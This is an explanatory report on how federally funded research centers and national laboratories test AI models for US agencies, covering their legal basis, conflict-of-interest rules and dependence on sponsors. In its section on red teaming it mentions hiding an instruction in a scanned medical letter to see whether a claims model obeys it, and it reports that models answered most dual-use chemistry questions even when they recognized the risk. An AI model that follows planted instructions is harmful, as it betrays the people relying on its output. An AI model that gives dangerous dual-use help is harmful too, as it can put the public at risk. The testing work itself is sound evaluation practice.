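# FFRDCs and national laboratories as testers of AI for the US government

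## What these institutions are and how they came to test AI

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs wants to use a commercial AI model to summarize disability claims and asks the Center for Enterprise Modernization whether the model is safe. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit, runs that center under contract for the department, the Treasury and the Social Security Administration.

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a contractor-run institution with a long-term tie to a federal agency. The agency, called its sponsor, establishes the FFRDC, funds most of its work and decides at least every five years whether to renew it. A written sponsoring agreement sets the center's mission and limits its outside work. A clause of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, allows an FFRDC only for a long-term research or development need that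 neither agency staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. The National Science Foundation's statistics office (NCSES) reprints the clause in its *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers*. In exchange for access to sensitive government and company data, the center must be objective, independent and free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other interests that could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage.

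### From wartime laboratories to a legal category

The arrangement grew out of the Second World War, when the government needed scientists it could not easily hire. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge worked on the atomic bomb. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the Radiation Laboratory, which worked on radar. Its peacetime successor, Lincoln Laboratory, opened in 1951. After the war the military wanted to keep these scientists, and contractors could pay them more than the civil service could and offer something closer to university life.

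Independence mattered as well as pay. The Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's adviser on technology, argued in *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995) that a center's standing as an honest broker depends at least as much on independence from its customers as on independence from industry. Federal employees and officers may find it hard to judge equipment that their own boss ordered. The RAND Corporation, one of the earliest centers, settled in California partly to escape daily requests from Washington.

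A White House science council introduced the name FFRDC and the first common criteria in 1967. A center had to be a separate organizational unit, draw at least 70 percent of its money from the federal government (usually from one agency), and expect a relationship of about five years or more. The council excluded organizations engaged mainly in "routine quality control and testing." That exclusion is hard to apply to AI testing, because working out how to test a new kind of system is research, while running the same checks on every new model would look much more like routine work.

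In 1984 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy issued the first government-wide policy on the centers, and in 1990 its principles became part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Under the 1990 text, a center is expected to keep its objectivity and independence and also to provide "a quick response capability," nearly the opposite of what RAND had sought by moving west. The sponsoring agency still decides whether a center gets the status. The National Science Foundation keeps the official list, but it adds a center on written notice from the agency's head and does not judge whether the center qualifies.

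### The centers today

Marcy Gallo's Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026), updated in May, counts 41 centers and 12 sponsoring agencies. The centers spent over $31 billion of federal research and development money in fiscal year 2024, or 17 percent of the federal total. The Energy Department sponsors 16 centers and the Defense Department sponsors 10. The Defense Department has sponsored more than 70 over the years, most of which kept operating after losing FFRDC status. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the department from creating new ones.

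The Defense Department sorts the centers into three types, and the National Science Foundation uses the same scheme for its list.

| Type | Number | Main work | Example relevant to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development laboratory | 26 | Develops and prototypes new technology | Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose weapons scientists can tell when a chatbot's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous |
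| Study and analysis center | 10 | Advises on policy, strategy and the choice between options | The Systems and Analyses Center of the Institute for Defense Analyses, which helps the Pentagon's operational testing office judge weapons, some of them now AI-enabled |
| Systems engineering and integration center | 5 | Helps agencies specify, choose and test complex systems | MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, which does this work for defense programs, including those that use AI |

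Systems engineering centers do the work closest to product testing. Their Defense Department definition includes "testing and verification of performance," and the fuller wording in the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) adds the evaluation of programs that for-profit firms carry out. Under the same definition, these centers also help choose a system's design and write its requirements, so a center can test a system against requirements it helped write. MITRE runs six FFRDCs, including four of the five systems engineering centers. Those six spent about $2.4 billion in fiscal 2024.

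"National laboratory" is an Energy Department title, not a separate legal form. Of the department's 17 national laboratories, 16 are FFRDCs, and federal employees run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The 16 account for roughly two-thirds of all FFRDC spending. Half of that goes to Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. The government owns most of the national laboratories' sites and contractors operate them, but government ownership does not define an FFRDC. In 1995, Lincoln Laboratory was the only Defense Department FFRDC that occupied much government property.

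University affiliated research centers (UARCs) are similar to FFRDCs. There are 15, all with Defense Department sponsors, and like FFRDCs they have long-term ties to their sponsors, access to sensitive information and a duty to avoid conflicts of interest. They must belong to a university and include education in their mission, and they have more freedom to compete for other work. The department also oversees them less closely. Gallo notes that the primary sponsor of a Defense FFRDC must approve every piece of work before it goes on contract, whereas for UARCs the sponsoring service or agency oversees policy and contracts. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, once on the list of federal research centers, is now a UARC.

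The 41 centers were all founded for other purposes and came to test AI through contracts they already had. A sponsor can put an existing center to work on an urgent question in weeks, while an open competition for a new contractor takes months before work starts. Centers can also hold confidential information from several rival companies, which helps an agency compare their models. Many have the cleared staff and buildings that classified work requires.

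The law still bars a sponsor from giving a center work that the market could do as effectively, and this test becomes harder to meet as a commercial testing industry grows. The Defense Business Board, an advisory panel of executives, concluded in 2016 that for-profit firms could by then supply most of the technical services that once only an FFRDC could, but that conflicts of interest and access to confidential information were often sound reasons to use an FFRDC anyway. The same argument probably applies to AI. Where a company could write an equally good test, the case for a sponsored center has to rest on the confidential information it may see and on its having nothing to sell.

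### Evaluation, red teaming and assurance

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model or system can do, how it fails or whether its safeguards hold. The federal government's specialist in evaluating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is a small body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was known until the fall of 2026 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's page now gives its official name as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most documents about its work use "CAISI".

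FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a standardized test of 600 chemistry questions that came from a partnership between CAISI and the company Scale AI. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same procedure could yield a useful substance or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best model scored roughly 67 percent.

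Those scores measure capability. Scale also tested restraint and found that models that recognized a question as dual-use still answered it in most cases. Their willingness to answer did not follow the balance of risk and benefit as the researchers had expected. Neither the scores nor the restraint results establish how dangerous the models are. The important measure for security is "uplift," the help a model gives beyond what the user already knows, and a correct answer provides little uplift if the user could have found it in a textbook.

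Red teaming is testing by people who try to make a system fail or misbehave. Unlike a benchmark, which puts the same fixed questions to every model, a red teamer adapts, for example by rephrasing a refused request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. With the claims model, a red teamer might hide an instruction inside a scanned medical letter and see whether the model follows it. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the outcome depends on the attacker's skill, time and access. Developers frequently give testers versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can use these versions to learn what a model can do, but they also need the ordinary version to learn what a member of the public could get out of it.

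Assurance is the wider process of finding, assessing and managing an AI system's risks so that someone can decide whether to use it. It includes evaluations and red teaming. For the claims model, the department would need to know how often a summary leaves out evidence that would change a decision, whether a caseworker would notice, and what happens when the vendor replaces the model with a new version. A model could do very well on public benchmarks and still be a poor choice for this job, or do badly on them and still be a good choice if caseworkers read every file in full and use the summary only as an index.

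### Whose test it is

Standards bodies classify a test by the interests of whoever performs it. In NIST's scheme, the first party is generally the supplier, the second party is the purchaser or user, and a third party is independent of both and has no interest in their dealings. NIST lists the government separately and describes its role as unique. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that coordinates US standards, defines the parties in much the same way. ANSI's *conformity assessment approaches* requires a third party to be independent of both the product's provider and its user or customer.

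The developer's own testing of the claims model before the sale was first-party. When MITRE's center tests the model for the Department of Veterans Affairs, the test is better described as second-party, because a specialist is carrying it out on the buyer's behalf. One could argue that the center is a third party, since it neither makes the model nor will use it, but it works on the buyer's instructions and depends on the buyer for money and renewal, which is hard to reconcile with independence from the customer.

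How a laboratory's testing is classified depends on the client. When a national laboratory examines a frontier model because another agency is worried about weapons risks, and that agency is not considering a purchase, the work is closer to NIST's separate category for government. Energy Department laboratories can also work for nongovernmental clients within limits, and a test that a developer commissions and pays for is closer to first-party testing.

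Second-party testing has merits. A buyer has good reason to want the truth about a product before the purchase, because it loses out if the product is bad. ANSI also accepts that second-party tests may, in some circumstances, serve as a basis for third-party certification. But the buyer's interest can reverse once it has spent the money. An official who championed the claims model, announced it and built a budget around it may not welcome a report of serious errors, and the tester still answers to that official's agency.

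### Independence and credibility

A tester is independent if it can choose its methods and report unwelcome conclusions without losing money, access or position. It may be independent of the developer but not the sponsor, or the reverse, so it helps to assess the two relationships separately.

The greatest strength of FFRDCs as testers is their independence from the developer. The Office of Technology Assessment described terms under which defense centers agreed not to make a profit, manufacture products or work for commercial clients. A center under those terms gains nothing when a particular AI company wins a contract. It may still need the company's cooperation, because only the developer can provide an unreleased model or one without safeguards. A developer that dislikes a result could share less the next time.

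Independence from the sponsor is harder to achieve, because the agency that receives a center's findings also funds and renews the center. In federal research statistics, NCSES (2024) moved FFRDCs from the category of outside performers to the one that covers agencies themselves. That is an accounting decision and does not show whether any particular test was independent. Dependence on a sponsor also does not always lead a center to agree with it. In the 1950s, some of the centers' strategic studies disputed established military policy, and part of the history of the Defense centers is researchers protecting their freedom while sponsors pressed for results they could use immediately.

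A result's credibility with outsiders depends on what they can see as well as on who did the testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, offers car safety as a comparison. Government researchers crash cars into walls, analyze the data and share it with the public, so skeptics can examine it. An FFRDC has no general duty to share its data with the public. The regulation requires it to disclose its affairs fully only to its sponsoring agency.

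Testers sometimes have a sound technical reason for secrecy. Scale kept DualChem's data private because models learn widely distributed tests, which makes a high score mean little. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions were fair. Even if a center resists pressure from both the developer and the sponsor, the public may have only its word for the results. A developer has strong commercial reasons to flatter its product, but it can earn some trust by publishing a test that anyone can rerun.

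## The conflict-of-interest rules and what they cover

An FFRDC's standing as a fair tester depends largely on a few paragraphs of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The long-standing version is in section 35.017, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, but most agencies have used a rewritten version since 2025. Both versions mainly address contractors that might undercut competitors or mislead the government, so they fit some problems in AI testing better than others.

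### Special access and the duties that come with it

A center's special access covers government staff, equipment and property as well as sensitive data. For AI testing, supplier data matters most. A developer might give a tester an unreleased model, the model's hidden instructions or a log of past safety failures. Any of these would be valuable to competitors, and a developer would be reluctant to show them to a tester that sold its own models.

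In return, the center must conduct its business in a way that suits its special relationship with the government, operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, be free of organizational conflicts of interest, and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsoring agency.

Under *35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC*, a sponsoring agency that sets up a center or changes its basic mission must ensure that the center is free of organizational conflicts and discloses its affairs to the primary sponsor (the lead agency when several share a center). The agency must also have enough in-house expertise to evaluate the center's work objectively. This is hard to do for AI, because an agency often turns to a center when it has too few specialists to do the work itself.

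Neither version of the regulation defines objectivity or independence, so it would be hard for a center to prove that it had met either standard, or for a critic to prove otherwise. In practice, the sponsor decides whether a center has met them.

An FFRDC is not supposed to use its special access to compete with the private sector. Its sponsoring agreement or the sponsor's policies must also bar it from competing with other organizations for federal contracts, except contracts to operate an FFRDC. So a center that had seen how several developers' models fail on medical records could not use that knowledge to build and sell a medical-records model. It also could not bid against a commercial testing firm for an agency's open contract to evaluate chatbots. It may still answer an agency's request for information about its capabilities, unless the sponsor objects.

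The sponsoring agreement must state whether a center may work for anyone other than its sponsor and, if so, under what procedures and limits. These other clients, termed "nonsponsors" in the regulation, include organizations outside the federal government, so an AI developer could pay a center for testing if the agreement allowed it. When the client is another federal agency, the work must fit the center's mission or special competency and must not be otherwise available from the private sector.

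### The rewritten regulation and its legal force

Executive Order 14275 led to a rewrite of the entire Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) in 2025. The FAR Council, the interagency body that maintains the regulation, moved the FFRDC provisions into a new Subpart 35.4, which it published online under the title *FAR Overhaul*. The Council kept the existing duties and made one stricter.

| Duty or limit | Long-standing text | Rewritten text | Change |
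|---|---|---|---|
| Operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence | 35.017(a)(2) | 35.402(c)(2) | "Is required to" becomes "must" |
| Be free of organizational conflicts of interest | 35.017(a)(2) and 35.017-2(h) | 35.402(c)(3) and 35.404(h)(3) | None of substance |
| Fully disclose its affairs to the sponsoring agency | 35.017(a)(2) and 35.017-2(h) | 35.402(c)(4) and 35.404(h)(4) | None of substance |
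| Do not use special access to compete with the private sector | 35.017(a)(2) | 35.402(d) | "Not the Government's intent" becomes "must not" |
| Do not compete for federal contracts | 35.017-1(c)(4) | 35.403(b)(4) | The parent organization is exempt in both |
| Work for others only when the private sector cannot supply it | 35.017(a)(2) | 35.402(d) | "Other than the sponsoring agency" becomes "agencies other than its sponsor" |

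The most important change is to the rule on using special access. The old sentence only described the government's intent, so a center could hardly breach it. The new sentence prohibits centers from using that access to compete with companies. It is broader than the ban in the sponsoring agreement, which covers only federal contracts, because it also applies to competition for private customers.

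The new wording on outside work is less clear. It probably covers private clients, because the rewritten definition of a nonsponsor still includes organizations outside the government, but the phrase "agencies other than its sponsor" could be read as excluding them.

The Council's model text takes effect at an agency only when that agency adopts it through a "class deviation," which is a formal departure from the regulation for a whole category of contracts, according to the National Law Review. Nearly all federal agencies have done so, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). These deviations are meant to be temporary but have no fixed end date. For example, DoD's deviation for Part 9, on contractor qualifications, remains in effect until DoD rescinds it or the new text enters the regulations.

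Section 35.017 remains the formal regulation. On September 18, 2026, the Council proposed replacing it, with comments due by October 19 and no date given for a final rule. Wiley's running summary, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), warns that the formal proposals have sometimes gone farther than the deviations, so the final wording may differ from the text in use now. For now, the four duties apply at every agency, under Subpart 35.4 where the agency has adopted the deviation and under 35.017 where it has not. They bind the center mainly through its contract and sponsoring agreement, and an agreement that uses the old wording may stay in place until its next renewal.

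The duties may also become temporary. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Part 1 has a sunset provision that ends rules not required by statute after four years unless the Council renews them. The principles behind the FFRDC rules came from a 1984 policy letter rather than an act of Congress, so the provision would seem to cover most of those rules.

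### Three kinds of organizational conflict

A center must be free of organizational conflicts of interest. The existing definition of these conflicts is short and mentions only impaired objectivity and unfair competitive advantage. Decisions in contract disputes have produced three standard categories. The fullest official account of them is in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a rule that the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA proposed that January.

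**Unequal access to information** arises when a company or its affiliate has information from the government that other bidders lack and that could help it win a contract. Suppose a developer is helping an agency organize its case files and comes across the private questions the agency will use to choose an AI model. The developer could train its model on those questions before the competition. The usual remedy is a firewall between the employees who have the information and those who prepare the bid. With AI, the firewall also has to keep the information out of the training data.

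**Biased ground rules** arise when a company materially influences the requirements or evaluation criteria for a contract it may then try to win. For example, a consulting firm might write an agency's requirements for AI testing and ask for a type of report that only its own software produces. The concern applies even if the firm skews the competition by accident. An agency can respond by barring the firm from the later contract for a set period.

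**Impaired objectivity** arises when a company has a financial or other reason to give biased advice. An agency might hire a firm to judge whether a model's error rate is acceptable without realizing that the firm earns a commission on sales of the model. A firewall usually does little to remove this conflict, because the whole firm benefits from the commission no matter which employees do the testing.

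Impaired objectivity is the category that matters most for testers. In ordinary contracting, companies that lose a federal contract can protest on this ground to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The law firm Ward & Berry's *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* (2026) reported in January that the GAO had upheld three such protests within about six months. But a sponsor can give its center a testing task without a competition, so often there is no losing bidder to protest.

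Experience alone is not a conflict of interest. The 2025 proposal distinguishes an unfair advantage from the "natural advantage" of having done similar work, and calls for contracting officers to rely on hard facts rather than suspicion. A center that has tested 20 models for an agency will know more about the agency's needs than a newcomer, and the rules do not penalize it for that.

### What became of the 2025 proposal

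Congress asked for clearer rules in December 2022, when it passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act. The act directed the FAR Council to write new standards but set none itself, as Inside Government Contracts' *The Proposed FAR Rule on OCIs* (2025) notes. The agencies had proposed new conflict rules in 2011, but they never finished them and withdrew them in 2021.

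The January 2025 proposal would put the three categories into the regulation and provide standard contract clauses. If a contracting officer saw a potential conflict, bidders would have to disclose all relevant information about it. After the award, the contractor would have to promptly report any conflict that arose or was discovered. Once the government approved a contractor's plan for managing a conflict, the plan would become part of the contract. The duty to report new conflicts would be especially useful for AI testing, because a tester can sign a deal with a developer during a project.

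Two features would fit AI testing by FFRDCs less well. The new clauses would apply to commercial services but not to commercial products, so they might cover a model bought as an online service but not the same model bought as licensed software. A contracting officer could also accept a risk of impaired objectivity if it was manageable and the expected benefits outweighed it. An FFRDC's duty to be free of conflicts has no such exception, and it is unclear how the two standards would work together.

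None of this has taken effect. The Council left the proposal out when it rewrote Part 3, on business ethics, in September 2025. It promised that the changes "will be addressed in subsequent policy," according to the law firm Schwabe. Later that month the proposal was still on the regulatory agenda in the Federal Register (2025). In June 2026 the Council formally proposed the new Part 3, which Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process* describes as governing personal rather than organizational conflicts. The Office of Senator Ernst's *Letter to OFPP*, which cites a list of open cases from July 17, 2026, asks the Council when it will carry out the 2022 act.

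For now, the older organizational conflict-of-interest rules in Part 9 still apply. Fox Rothschild found that the agencies' deviations make mostly minor changes to Part 9 and keep all the existing clauses. The Council formally proposed a new Part 9 in September 2026, again without a date for a final rule.

Some agencies fill the gap with their own clauses. An Energy Department clause requires contractors to disclose conflicts that emerge during the work. The Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security have rules on plans for managing conflicts. A center's obligations can therefore depend on which agency's contract it works under.

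### A center that tests a model it uses

Suppose an agency wants an AI model to summarize disability claims and asks a center to write the benchmark for choosing one. The center's employees already use a model from Developer A every day for drafting, coding and research. The agency then asks the center to run the benchmark on Developer A's model and a rival from Developer B, and plans to buy the better one.

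**Work for others.** An agency that sponsors a center can have it both write and run an AI benchmark, as long as the work fits the center's mission. Any other agency would need the sponsor's permission and could use the center only for work the private sector can't provide. Since commercial firms also write and run AI benchmarks, the agency would have to explain why none of them could do the job.

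The center may receive confidential information from both developers. It may not use that information to build a rival product, and it may not bid to supply the claims model. It has no plans to do either, so the competition rules do not affect this case.

**Unequal access to information.** Developer A is bidding, though the center is not. If the center's staff used Developer A's model to draft the benchmark questions, the questions passed through a system that Developer A may run, and the company may have kept a copy, depending on the license. Developer A would then have seen part of the test in advance, and Developer B would not.

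It is unclear whether this meets the proposed definition, which refers to information from the government, because the questions here would have come from the center. A careful center would write private test questions on a system that neither developer can read.

**Biased ground rules.** This definition is aimed at a company that shapes a competition in its own favor. The center wrote the evaluation criteria, but it will not sell the agency a model. The benchmark could still favor Developer A, because the center's staff have spent two years learning to phrase requests for that developer's model and will probably phrase the test requests the same way. The other model may then do worse for reasons unrelated to disability claims. The conflict rules do not cover this problem, but better test design could reduce it, for example by letting each developer adapt the instructions to its own model.

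**Impaired objectivity** is the closest fit. The center earns nothing if Developer A wins, but it chose that company's model, paid for it and trained its staff on it. A poor test result would call that choice into question. The proposed definition covers "financial or other interests," which is broad enough to include the center's stake in its choice.

A contracting officer would still need facts about the center's dealings with Developer A. An ordinary license at the standard price would probably not be enough to establish a conflict, since many large organizations now buy from AI developers. It would be much more serious if the center received a discount that depended on its continued goodwill, or if the manager who chose Developer A's model also approved the test report.

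If the officer found a conflict, the rules might still allow the test. The 2025 proposal lists ways to avoid a conflict, including designing the work so that it requires no subjective judgment and getting advice from more than one contractor. Here, the center could score answers against a fixed key instead of relying on its staff's opinion, or the agency could have a second tester repeat the comparison.

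**Disclosure.** The duty of full disclosure clearly applies, so the center must tell its sponsor about the license. A useful disclosure would include the price, who chose the model and whether staff used it to write the questions. If another agency ordered the test, the FFRDC rules do not entitle that agency to the same disclosure, so it would have to ask for one in its own contract. The rules do not require the center to tell Developer B or the public.

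### What a check of written policies can show

The Defense Department has its own instruction for FFRDCs, numbered 5000.77. In the definitions Gallo takes from it, study and analysis centers provide "independent and objective analysis and advice" and systems engineering centers work "with independence and objectivity." The definition of a research and development laboratory does not include independence or objectivity, and its list of tasks includes transferring new technology to the private sector. The duties in the purchasing regulation still apply to laboratories.

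GAO found in a 2019 report (GAO-20-31) that all five of the Defense Department's study and analysis centers had conflict-of-interest policies that complied with the requirements. Such a check has some value, because a center needs a policy before it can enforce one. It can establish that each center has assigned responsibility for conflicts and told its staff what to report.

It cannot show whether an analyst reported owning shares in a company, whether a manager took the analyst off the project, or whether a center ever turned down a task because of a conflict. To find out, an auditor would have to sample finished projects, check the financial disclosures of the staff on each one, and compare early drafts with the final reports. Even then, the audit might miss conflicts that staff had failed to report.

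GAO's finding is also limited evidence about AI testing. It covers study centers, while systems engineering centers and national laboratories do work closer to product testing. It predates the common use of commercial language models at work, so it does not show how a center would handle the license with Developer A.

### What the rules leave out

The ban on competing for federal contracts does not apply to a center's parent organization or the parent's other subsidiaries. A nonprofit could run an FFRDC with access to developers' confidential data while another of its divisions sells AI testing to the government. Universities, nonprofits and industrial firms all operate FFRDCs, and the exemption makes sense because a university, for example, might refuse to run a laboratory if doing so barred its other researchers from competing for federal contracts.

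Other rules partly close this gap. The center would probably breach the ban on misusing its access if it passed a developer's data to a sister division. The definitions in the 2025 proposal would also count the interests of a company's affiliates, so the parent's business could create a conflict even though the parent was free to pursue it. But that conflict might go unnoticed, because the sponsor's duty to ensure disclosure covers a center's affairs "as an FFRDC," which may not include the parent's other business.

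The public has no right to these disclosures. The rewritten Part 35 says that agencies "should" share the results of research and development contracts with other parts of the government and the private sector, subject to security and data-protection rules, but this recommendation does not cover conflicts of interest. Someone who read a published comparison of the two claims models might never learn that the testers used one of them every day. Confidentiality is a weak reason to withhold this information, because a statement that a center licenses a company's model would rarely reveal a trade secret. Scientific journals routinely print such statements beside the research.

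The most serious gap is that the rules do not treat a center's dependence on its sponsoring agency as an organizational conflict. They are designed to identify contractors whose interests run against the government's. The 2025 proposal describes the harm from impaired objectivity as the government getting poor value or work that is "biased against the Government's interest." But if the head of the agency has already announced the purchase of Developer A's model, the center's dependence on the agency gives it a reason to understate a bad result. Nor do the rules require the center to report pressure from the sponsor to anyone outside the agency.

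The broader duties arguably cover this case already, because a center that softened its findings to please a sponsor would not be operating in the public interest with objectivity and independence. The sponsor must assess the center's ability to maintain its objectivity and independence before renewing the agreement. But that assessment also covers how quickly the center responds and how well it knows the sponsor's needs, and the outcome is approved by the head of the sponsoring agency, who in the claims case is the official who announced the purchase.

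## Who sets the tasks and pays: dependence on the sponsor

The conflict-of-interest rules do not cover a center's dependence on the government, which is easiest to see in how the center gets its work. Often one office oversees a center and another pays for a test, and each has some control over the result.

### From request to report

Suppose a Navy office is about to buy an AI model that predicts when ships' engines will fail, and wants MITRE's National Security Engineering Center to test it first. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.77, *DOD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), lays out the steps.

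The Navy office requests the work by writing a project description that covers the question, methods, schedule and products. It must also explain why an FFRDC should do the work. The office may consult the center's staff as it writes, and probably would for an AI test, since they are likely to know more about test design. The center can argue for a harder test, such as one that includes data from older ships, but the office that wants to buy the model is responsible for the description that goes into the contract.

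The center's primary sponsor approves requests for work. At the Defense Department, the sponsor is a senior official who oversees the center for the whole department. The official decides whether the work suits the center's core competencies and ranks requests when there are too many. The instruction does not require the official to judge whether the proposed test is tough enough.

The Navy office finds the money and assigns someone to monitor the project as it proceeds and pass any concerns to the primary sponsor or the contracting staff. The office would therefore probably hear about a bad result well before the final report.

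The instruction leaves the process for pre-publication review to each center's sponsoring agreement, so no single rule covers who may review a draft or delay its publication. After finishing the work, the center must file the results with the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's research library, unless they are Top Secret or fall into a few other restricted categories. The library shares much of its collection with contractors and universities, but filed reports are not necessarily public. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in August 2025 the Pentagon ordered the library to shrink from 193 employees to 41.

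A center can also choose some of its own research questions. The Department of Defense allows independent research that the primary sponsor knows about but does not direct. MITRE's center could use funds for such research to develop a general method for testing predictive models, then propose that method when the Navy asks for a test.

The Department of Homeland Security has a similar process. An office proposes a task, a program office certifies that it suits an FFRDC, and the requesting office usually pays and receives the report. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2024) counted 732 of these task orders at the department's centers between September 2014 and February 2023. In both departments, an office can commission and pay for a test of a product it already wants, and see the results first.

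### Renewal, staff caps and the ban on new centers

Before renewing a defense center's agreement for up to five years, the primary sponsor must review whether the department still needs the center, whether anyone else could do the work as effectively, and how well the center has performed. The under secretary for research and engineering then approves or rejects the result of the review.

Renewal rarely involves a rival bidder. GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022) examined the 11 contracts then in force for the 10 defense centers and found that the Department of Defense had awarded all of them without competition. Sponsors did look for alternatives. For the Center for Naval Analyses, a hired firm identified 1,645 possible replacements and narrowed them to 21. All 21 could do the work in their own fields, but the sponsor concluded that only the existing center had every skill in one organization.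 That standard favors the incumbent, which has served the Navy since 1942 and has had time to match its skills to the Navy's needs.

The Energy Department puts its laboratory contracts up for competition more often, though not always. Gallo notes that one contract for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory dates from 1964. In 2009 the department estimated that a competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. It also said new contractors had mostly performed no better than the old ones.

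The contract sets the terms, but the money arrives through separate projects, so a five-year contract does not guarantee five years of work. In 2020, for example, MITRE won an $862 million contract to run a Homeland Security center for five years, and the department later raised the ceiling to $1.42 billion. Those figures are the most the department can order under the contract, and it is free to order less.

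Congress also caps how much staff time the Defense Department can buy from its centers. The cap is measured in staff-years of technical effort, each equal to 1,810 paid hours of work by scientists, engineers, analysts and similar professionals. In fiscal 2021 the limit was 6,053 staff-years, of which study and analysis centers could use 1,148. Intelligence programs have their own limits, and work for other agencies does not count toward the cap. Demand is much higher than the cap, according to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)*.

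The cap can help or harm a center's independence. A center with a waiting list can risk annoying one customer because others want its hours. But limited hours also let the primary sponsor put an awkward project at the bottom of the list without refusing it. Defense officials told GAO in 2018 that the cap pushed some work into later years. With a delay that long, a vendor could replace an AI model before testing begins.

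The ban on new defense centers, renewed yearly since 1993, makes the existing ones harder to replace. The department cannot set up a new center dedicated to AI testing, and if it let an existing center deteriorate, it could not simply found another. The ban also prevents an official who dislikes a center's findings from creating a new center more likely to agree with him or her.

### What sponsors know about their centers

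Renewal is supposed to reward good work, so defense sponsors assess each center every year on technical quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness. The annual assessment does not cover independence, although the five-year review does. Most sponsors ask the offices that ordered the projects how satisfied they were. One sponsor told GAO that a score of three out of five or lower leads to a discussion of whether the center needs to correct something.

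These surveys may miss the failure that matters in testing, which is a weak test that pleases the sponsor. If the Navy office wanted good news about its engine model and got it, it might give the center top marks for a weak test. A center that found serious faults could score lower for being slow or difficult. The surveys are better suited to finding other real problems, such as late reports and poor communication.

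Sponsors of six of the 10 defense centers said they struggled to measure the centers' effectiveness, partly because the benefits of research can take years to appear. The under secretary's office, which oversees the whole program, was not guaranteed to receive the annual assessments. It had met resistance when it asked for other details, such as spending on individual projects. GAO recommended in 2022 that sponsors share performance information every year, and the department agreed. As of June 2025 the recommendation was still open, with a revised instruction under review.

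Homeland Security's problem was instead that many customers did not reply. The response rate fell from 83 percent in fiscal 2021 to 46 percent in fiscal 2023 at the center MITRE runs for the department, and from 100 percent in fiscal 2019 to 43 percent in fiscal 2023 at the one RAND runs. The program office had not checked whether the people who answered differed from those who did not, and told GAO that its staff already knew from experience how program managers behaved. It had also stopped analyzing written comments comprehensively when it changed its annual assessments from reports to slides. The fiscal 2022 slides included three ratings of only partly meeting the standard, all without explanation.

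Homeland Security surveys its customers on 11 measures, including objectivity and independence, and each customer scores the center from "Unsatisfactory" to "Exceptional." This is better than not asking about independence, but the customer giving the score may have wanted a particular answer.

### Does a long relationship protect candor?

The purchasing regulation treats a long relationship as supporting independence. A consulting firm that must win its next contract from the same Navy office has a reason to avoid upsetting it. A center with a five-year agreement, likely renewal and no rival bidders has less to fear from one disappointed customer. Its analysts may also stay longer than the officials they advise. An analyst could still be there when the engines fail, even if the official who championed the engine model moved to another post after two years.

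Sponsors make a version of this argument. They cited independence and freedom from conflicts of interest among their reasons for more than half of the noncompetitive defense awards in the 2022 review. This is weak evidence, because the sponsors were defending a choice they had already made.

The opposing argument is that a defense center has few other sources of income if the government turns against it. The rules that keep it free of conflicts with industry also restrict its outside work, whereas a commercial tester that loses the Navy as a customer can look for work at a bank or a hospital.

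Both arguments depend on how much the government would lose by ending the work. If the center alone has the knowledge and data, a sensible official will put up with unwelcome reports. The center loses that protection if the official thinks the work is unnecessary or is willing to accept the loss.

### The 2025 cut to the operational testing office

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) has run a study and analysis center for the Pentagon since 1956. One of its largest roles was technical analysis for the operational testing office, which Congress created to judge whether weapons work under realistic conditions. By law, a major weapon cannot go into full production without that office's assessment.

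On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also replaced its acting director. His memo required the office to end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times. After 60 days the office could ask for some contractors back, subject to review by the deputy secretary.

Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the change would return the office to its legal role as an oversight body and place more trust in the military services, DefenseScoop reported. This argument is reasonable, since the services have their own test teams and a second layer of review takes time and money even when it finds nothing new.

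In June, IDA's president told his staff he had received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office. His letter, quoted in CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*, said the lost funding affected the whole institute and that IDA could not keep its current number of staff. IDA had considered such an outcome unlikely.

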